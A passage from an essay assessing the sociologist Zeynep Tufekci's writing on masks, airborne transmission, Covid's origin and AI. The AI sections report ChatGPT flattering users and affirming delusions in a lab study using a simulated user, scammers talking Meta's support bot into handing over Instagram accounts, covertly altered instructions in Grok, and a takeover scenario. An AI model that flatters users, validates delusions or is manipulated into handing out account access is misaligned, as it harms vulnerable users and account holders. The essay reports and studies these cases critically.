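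She went on to co-author a review of the evidence for masks, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its preprint had more than 365,000 views by early 2021, according to UNC's *Getting the big things right* (2021). In May 2020 she and more than 100 experts signed a letter asking every American governor to require cloth masks in public places.

### The Cochrane dispute

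Cochrane publishes systematic reviews of medical research, which doctors give a lot of weight. In January 2023 it updated a review, led by the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson, of ways to slow respiratory viruses. The review pooled trials with about 277,000 participants and concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to how many people catch a flu-like or Covid-like illness. It estimated a 5 per cent reduction, with a range from 16 per cent fewer cases to 9 per cent more. Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence masks made any difference, and the Times columnist Bret Stephens used the review to argue that mask mandates had failed.

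Tufekci replied in the Times on 10 March 2023 with "Here's Why the Science Is Clear That Masks Work". Her main point was that most of these trials tested what happens when researchers hand out masks or encourage people to wear them, and many participants didn't wear them. In the largest trial, in Bangladesh, the campaign raised mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 per cent. Most of the other trials predated Covid. On the same day Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, said it was "inaccurate and misleading" to read the review as showing that masks don't work, and called its results inconclusive.

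Jefferson and his co-authors had not agreed to this. He stood by the findings and complained that Soares-Weiser had made it seem that journalists could pressure Cochrane into changing its reviews.

He and Tufekci were partly answering different questions. The first is whether a mask filters out particles, which an engineer can measure, and it does. The second is whether telling millions of people to wear masks will reduce infections. A health minister needs to know this, and the results should include people who ignore the advice. Tufekci's headline fits the first question much better than the second. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies*, a later review, makes the same distinction, calling the efficacy of masks well established in controlled settings and the real-world evidence "limited and mixed". Tufekci was right in March 2020 that the official arguments against masks were bad,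 but it is still uncertain how much good the new advice did.

### Airborne transmission

She has a stronger record on ventilation. Early in the pandemic, health authorities thought that Covid spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and droplets that fall to the ground within a couple of metres. If the virus also travels in aerosols, particles small enough to float, it can build up in a badly ventilated space and infect people across the room. Tufekci argued for ventilation in The Atlantic in July 2020. The CDC acknowledged airborne transmission that October, and medical journals were beginning to accept it by spring 2021, while the WHO still avoided the phrase, according to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*.

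This argument came from aerosol scientists, who had been making it for months, and 239 scientists had backed an appeal to the health authorities that same July. Tufekci's contribution was to understand it early and explain it to a large audience. She then joined some of these scientists as a co-author of *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (2021), a review in the journal *Science*.

She also worked with them on why the resistance had lasted so long. In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) trace it to 1910, when the American health official Charles Chapin was trying to discredit the old belief that disease came from bad air. Chapin argued that infection through the air was very unlikely, and later generations of doctors treated that as settled.

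### The origin of Covid

In March 2025 Tufekci published a Times column called "We Were Badly Misled About the Event That Changed Our Lives". She argued that prominent scientists and officials had shut down discussion of whether the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Her best evidence was a set of private messages from early 2020 in which the virologist Kristian Andersen and several colleagues took a laboratory leak seriously. Weeks later they published a paper dismissing every laboratory scenario as implausible.

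In 2021 Tufekci told Conversations with Tyler that virology is a small field, and that the Western scientists journalists kept quoting were colleagues of Wuhan's researchers. She said they all stood to face stricter regulation if a laboratory was to blame for the pandemic. She thought journalists should have consulted biosafety specialists. She said the evidence at that point was "compatible with almost everything".

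Virologists who favour a natural origin already had answers to both points. Andersen told a congressional committee in 2023 that he had changed his mind as new data arrived, as scientists are supposed to do. The evidence had also grown since 2021. Michael Worobey and colleagues (2022) showed that the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, even when the patients had no known link to it. Other researchers found genetic material from both the virus and raccoon dogs, which can catch it, in the same market swabs. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group judged that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had withheld.

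Tufekci's column is stronger on how scientists behaved than on where the virus came from. The scientists could have misled the public about their doubts and still have been right that the virus came from the market. So this case can't yet be counted for or against her record, and without China's data it may never be.

### Tenure and the need for outsiders

Tufekci was a finalist for the 2022 Pulitzer Prize for Commentary, which Melinda Henneberger of The Kansas City Star won. The Pulitzer Prizes (2022) said her "insightful, often prescient" columns on the pandemic and American culture "brought clarity to the shifting official guidance".

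Tufekci expected the mask op-ed to end her career as a public writer. She was contradicting the CDC and the WHO at the start of a pandemic, without a medical degree, and thought readers might see her as something close to an anti-vaccine campaigner. She published it anyway because she had tenure. Universities grant tenure so that professors can say unpopular things, and she saw no point in having it if she wouldn't use it then. "We're supposed to speak up for others," she told UNC.

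Medical professionals wrote to thank Tufekci, and she wondered why they hadn't written the piece themselves. One of them, S. Vincent Rajkumar, a Mayo Clinic professor who edits a medical journal, told Smith that he hadn't had the guts. Tufekci was outside the field and did not depend on its leaders for grants or promotion. She also had tenure, but so did plenty of senior medical professors, so that can't be the whole explanation.

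She doesn't think this is a good way to run public health. In an ideal world, she told Smith, "people like me are kind of superfluous", because anonymous experts and civil servants would give sound advice. When the authorities failed, she would have liked universities to set up their own advisory body. She thinks even a lone critic who turns out to be right does some damage, because the public can't easily tell that critic from a quack.

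## Research and public argument on artificial intelligence

Tufekci gave talks about AI years before ChatGPT. In a 2016 TED talk, "Machine intelligence makes human morals more important", she described hiring software that might reject people at risk of depression without being programmed to do so. In her 2017 talk, "We're building a dystopia just to make people click on ads", she discussed YouTube's recommendations and dismissed killer robots as "a distant threat". She thought people should mainly fear how those in power would use AI to control and manipulate them.

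Some of her examples from that time appear in a summary by The Scholarly Kitchen (2018), a blog about academic publishing. One was that advertising software might learn to sell trips to Las Vegas to people with bipolar disorder just as they enter a manic phase. Another was that Facebook had already run experiments in which a small change to a message brought out hundreds of thousands of extra voters.

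Tufekci returned to hiring in an interview for GZERO's *Talking AI* at the Paris Peace Forum in late 2023. She argued that if an employer used software to find applicants who resemble its best staff, the software could still weed out people prone to depression or likely to join a union, even if the employer carefully corrected the results for racial and gender bias. AI can infer such things from social media posts. Investigating one applicant's union sympathies might once have cost $10,000, so employers rarely did it. If software can do it for 10 cents and be right 80 per cent of the time, she said, they will use it. These illustrative figures capture most of her later argument, that the software doesn't have to outperform a human investigator because no employer would have hired one for every applicant.

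Her first column on ChatGPT, in December 2022, was milder. In a passage reprinted on the Berkman Klein Center's page *What Would Plato Say About ChatGPT?* (2022), Tufekci recalled Plato's worry that writing would weaken people's memories. She said he was wrong, and that it would also be wrong to resist a tool that makes information easier to gather. She wanted governments to ensure that people could live with dignity even if machines made their skills obsolete, just as governments had eventually responded to mechanisation with a safety net and a minimum wage.

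In May 2023 Tufekci, Joseph Bak-Coleman, Carl Bergstrom and three other researchers called in the journal *Nature* for a body to assess the effects of digital technology, like the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research for governments. But technology companies hold most of the data on what their products do, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves. The new body would have much less to assess unless governments made the companies share their data.

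### Artificial good-enough intelligence

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed about as well as the best American models, apparently at a fraction of the cost. In her column on the release, *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, Tufekci criticized the industry for treating artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) as the real turning point. She said the world had already reached a different one, "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", which can disrupt society without matching people because it is adequate, cheap, fast and usable at scale.

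Whether a chatbot is good enough depends on the job. A chatbot that gets one fact in twenty wrong would be far too unreliable to do a pharmacist's work, but it could write scam emails perfectly well.

Tufekci developed the idea in a lecture at MIT that February and then in "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?". She gave that talk on 2 December 2025 at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, to nearly 10,000 people, by her lab's count, and again as the Fulbright lecture in Britain in June 2026. She argues that new technology transforms society by making things cheap and plentiful. Institutions rely on certain things being hard to make, and generative AI makes them easy by producing text, images, sound or video on request. She concludes that it can disrupt those institutions before AGI arrives, or even if it never does.

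### Cars and the printing press

The car is her favourite illustration of the first premise. Early commentators compared it with the horse, asking whether it was faster and looking forward to streets without manure. According to The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks*, she told the MIT audience that cars replaced horses because they were "so much more easily available". A few thousand cars would have changed cities little, but millions produced suburbs, traffic jams and a warmer climate.

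This describes cars well but doesn't fit every important technology. Nuclear weapons changed international politics even though they have never been cheap or plentiful. Capability also matters more than the slogan implies, since a machine must be able to do a job before its low price makes any difference.

Her other example is the printing press. The Catholic Church expected it to produce more Latin bibles and indulgences, but Martin Luther used it to attack the Church. In her NeurIPS abstract for *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, Tufekci writes that the resulting religious wars killed proportionally more people than "all other major wars and pandemics since combined".

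That is almost certainly false for the world as a whole. By the usual estimates, the two deadliest, the French Wars of Religion and the Thirty Years' War, together killed perhaps 7 to 12 million people, or at most about 2 per cent of everyone then alive. The Second World War alone killed about 3 per cent. The totals are closer for Europe, but the two world wars make the claim doubtful there too. It may be true for the German lands, where the Thirty Years' War killed somewhere between 15 and 35 per cent of the population.

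It is also hard to blame all those deaths on printing. The press was more than 160 years old when the Thirty Years' War began, and Catholic France ended up fighting on the Protestant side. Printing did help the Reformation spread, which is enough to support the first premise. But she shouldn't use the death toll, which turns a story about disruption into a nightmare.

### Proof by difficulty

Tufekci says that societies depend on "mechanisms of proof". Many of these work because people take the difficulty of making something as evidence that it is sincere, accurate or authentic. She argues similarly about protest that a huge crowd stopped proving that a movement was strong once phones made crowds easy to gather.

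If a good cover letter takes two hours to write, an applicant with twenty hours to spare can write ten. She picks the ten jobs she wants most, so an employer who gets one of her letters learns that the job is in her top ten. If AI cuts the time to two minutes, she can send 600 letters in the same twenty hours, and each employer learns only that the job is in her top 600. Employers also can no longer tell from the letter whether she can write.

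Employers then receive far more letters, all polished, and use AI to screen them. In *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, Ingram quotes a summary of the NeurIPS talk by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who points out that employers still have to choose somebody. They may fall back on university prestige or personal connections, which would hurt able applicants who have neither but used to write excellent letters.

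*Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert of applications on the website Freelancer.com, offers evidence for the effect Tufekci predicts. Employers there put a high value on applications tailored to the job before tools like ChatGPT appeared, but not afterwards. Using a model of this market, Galdin and Silbert estimated what would happen if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. Workers in the top fifth by ability would be hired 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. These estimates come from a simulation of one market for freelance work.

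The old filter had its own faults, since it favoured people with free time and fluent English. Tufekci told the MIT audience that she was "not nostalgic for the past", but she argues that breaking a flawed filter doesn't automatically produce a better one.

Sometimes the difficulty matters because it trains the person doing the work. Teachers assign essays on *Hamlet* for the practice, not because they need more of them. Tufekci told a radiology conference that "the pain is the point" (Klenske 2025, *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*). A school can recover the training by having students write the essay in class, but an employer can't easily make letters slow to write again.

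### Video as evidence

In August 2025 the television host Chris Cuomo shared a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI, that showed Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez speaking in Congress against a jeans advertisement. Ocasio-Cortez told him to use his critical thinking skills. In *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional* (2025), Tufekci argued that this advice would soon be useless, because fakers can also look for glitches and discard their worst attempts. She wrote that people had trusted video "exactly because it was difficult to fake".

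Cuomo could have looked up the speech, since Congress publishes its proceedings. Tufekci is more worried about people whom no reporter follows. If a camera catches someone scratching a neighbour's car, the culprit can say that the video is fake or produce another that shows somebody else doing it.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, agreed about the danger but wrote in *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact in the Face of AI Deception* that judges, lawyers and lawmakers had been working on it for years. Courts normally want a witness or a record to establish where a video came from, and have never relied only on how hard evidence is to fake. They coped when photographs became easy to alter. The difficulty of faking evidence probably matters more in disputes that never reach a judge, such as when a school disciplines a pupil or an employer investigates a complaint.

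Politics is an awkward case for Tufekci's argument. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport, though news agencies had photographed it. In *A.I. isn't sole problem; it's the disbelief it creates*, Tufekci argued that convincing fakes make real pictures easier to deny. But she called AI "but a fig leaf" in this case, because Trump's supporters already distrusted the press. A year later she conceded that deepfakes had done less damage to elections than many people had feared. Voters who want to believe the worst of a politician will accept a crude forgery. They never relied on the difficulty of faking evidence as proof that it was real, so they were less affected when faking it became easy.

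Her conclusion that disruption can come before AGI is therefore well supported, at least for hiring. She goes further in the paper's abstract, writing that good-enough AI can "unleash chaos and destruction". Whether it does depends on how quickly institutions find other kinds of proof, and so far the evidence for chaos is much weaker.

### "A useful toaster"

In the Fulbright lecture, Tufekci said that companies are selling the public "a human on a chip that is getting smarter" when AI is really "a useful toaster". Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) explains the remark by saying that AI does frequent, predictable tasks easily but struggles with work like complicated customer service.

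She expanded on this in a Times column on 30 June, "The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact". *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes passages in which she argues that language models can only estimate which answers are probable. She makes an exception for coding and other work that a computer can check automatically, but not for surgery, teaching or customer service.

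Her best example is Meta's AI customer service, which scammers talked into giving them control of more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. The other two are weaker because they are too old to show much about the AI of 2026. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer bad advice about a refund in November 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and McDonald's began testing its error-prone drive-through bot in 2021.

The toaster comparison is much less convincing now. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day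 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The institute turned off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but they also did original security research during the test.

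Tufekci could reply that both results fall under her exception, because a computer can check a proof and a break-in either works or doesn't. That is fair, but it makes the exception very broad. It would then include proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is not a frequent, predictable task, and finding a proof is much harder than checking one.

Tufekci's argument about reliability has better support. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find easy, basing them on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

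The comparison is also unnecessary to Tufekci's argument, because a forger needs only plausible material, and she called language models "plausibility engines" in a July 2025 column.

A cover letter has to sound sincere and a fake video has to look real, but a customer service bot has to give correct answers. AI can therefore be good enough to make letters and videos unreliable as proof, yet not good enough to replace customer service workers. More capable AI would improve the forgeries as well as the bots.

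### Does she distract from worse dangers?

Some people think all this misses the point. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagine AI that automates its own research, becomes superintelligent within a few years and may wipe out humanity. According to *Understanding AI as a social technology*, a post on the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, social shocks look like "irrelevant froth" to anyone convinced by such arguments. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Yascha Mounk makes a related complaint about commentators who refuse to take the technology seriously. Both passages are about the wider debate rather than Tufekci.

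Tufekci argues that AI can cause harm before AGI exists, which leaves open the possibility of AGI and of worse harm later. Her lab's *Executive Summary for AI and Society Lab at Princeton* accepts that many of the risks of powerful AI "deserve attention".

She is less even-handed elsewhere. The same summary calls the alternatives to its own concerns "far-fetched future scenarios", and in the DeepSeek column she mocks people for "fantasizing" about a rogue AI. Telling people that they have the wrong fears also encourages them to drop the fears they have. Tufekci often cites the economist Herbert Simon's point that abundant information makes attention scarce, which also applies to warnings about AI. The objection is a fair criticism of her rhetoric, but it doesn't refute her argument.

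At NeurIPS a man in the audience told Tufekci that he and his colleagues already knew about the problems of trust and truth. She answered that she mostly heard people in AI talk about mass unemployment and human extinction. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, whose report Ingram also quotes, thought both might be right, because developers may work on practical problems while the public debate is about imagined ones.

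### The AI and Society lab

Tufekci directs the AI and Society lab in Princeton's sociology department. Its staff page lists two research scientists, Ben Hawriluk and Peter Kirgis, both recent graduates of Princeton's public affairs programme, and a doctoral student, Sherrie Feng. Hawriluk also leads a team of 20 undergraduates. According to her lab profile, Tufekci is writing a book on the social implications of AI.

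The lab's main published result is about chatbots that encourage delusions. In 2025 newspapers reported on people who had come to believe strange and sometimes dangerous things during long conversations with ChatGPT. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT, 4o and 5, by having another AI model play a troubled or conspiracy-minded user. Each conversation began with one of 14 opening messages and ran for 20 turns. Two research assistants graded every reply for bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and good behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

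The team ran each conversation both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that lets other software query a model. Researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. But ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website version behaved worse. Testing through the API can therefore make a chatbot look worse or better than it is on the website.

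On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one piece of flattery per turn, according to the *LLM Spirals of Delusion* project page. The results had reversed when the team repeated its API test of ChatGPT-5 two months later.

The study is small, and its two graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours). Because the user was a machine, the study can't show how often real people become deluded. It is most useful as a warning about other people's tests. It doesn't test proof by difficulty. Kirgis lists another project with the lab that will use surveys and other methods to measure how attached people become to chatbots.

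Tufekci was already worried that a company can change a chatbot without telling anyone. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, apparently after somebody altered its hidden instructions. In *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind* (2025), she asked what it means if a single engineer can affect what millions of people believe. Her lab expects companies to run chatbots as they ran social media, keeping people talking in order to sell advertising. She raised the same fear in her 2017 TED talk, though the software doing the persuading can now hold a conversation.

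### Regulating uses

Tufekci doesn't think governments can stop AI from spreading. A country can guard enriched uranium, but some AI models fit on a USB stick, and anyone who has the file can copy it. In the DeepSeek column she called American limits on chip exports futile and wanted the government to strengthen computer networks against attack instead. The December cyber tests seem to support her advice on networks. Her case against export limits is weaker, because a policy that only delays a rival can still give the government time to prepare.

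She is much keener on regulating what people do with AI. She told GZERO that she would ban facial recognition on phones, just as governments ban heavy metals in food, even though the technology will still exist. She expects regulators to get things wrong at first and wants them to keep revising the rules. She thinks they should start early because companies are hard to restrain once they are making money from a product.

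In the Fulbright lecture she accused companies of "digital pollution" that nobody requires them to clean up. The comparison suits cover letters well, because the company that sells the writing tool gets paid while the flood of letters burdens employers and other applicants.

It also explains her criticism of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which she says reduces a public crisis to individual consent. One person's consent can't protect everyone else from pollution, and applicants can't meaningfully consent to software inferring that they are prone to depression if they don't know it can. Her criticism is a little unfair, though, because the law makes consent only one of several legal grounds for using data and gives companies duties whether or not anyone has clicked "accept".

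Her greatest policy worry is how governments and companies may respond if text, voices and video no longer prove that a person is real. They might turn to iris scans, which would leave a handful of companies holding biometric records on billions of people. Governments might also decide that courts should trust only footage from official cameras. In 2017 she told her TED audience that Orwell's *1984* was the wrong dystopia for this century, but in December 2025 she told radiologists that her nightmare was "less Terminator and more Big Brother".

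She would rather have tools that prove one thing without revealing everything else. Zero-knowledge proofs could let people show that they are over 18 without giving their name or date of birth. Cameras could also attach a cryptographic signature to each video, so that anyone could detect later changes. But a signed video can still be a recording of a fake playing on a screen, and nobody may believe people whose cameras don't sign their videos.
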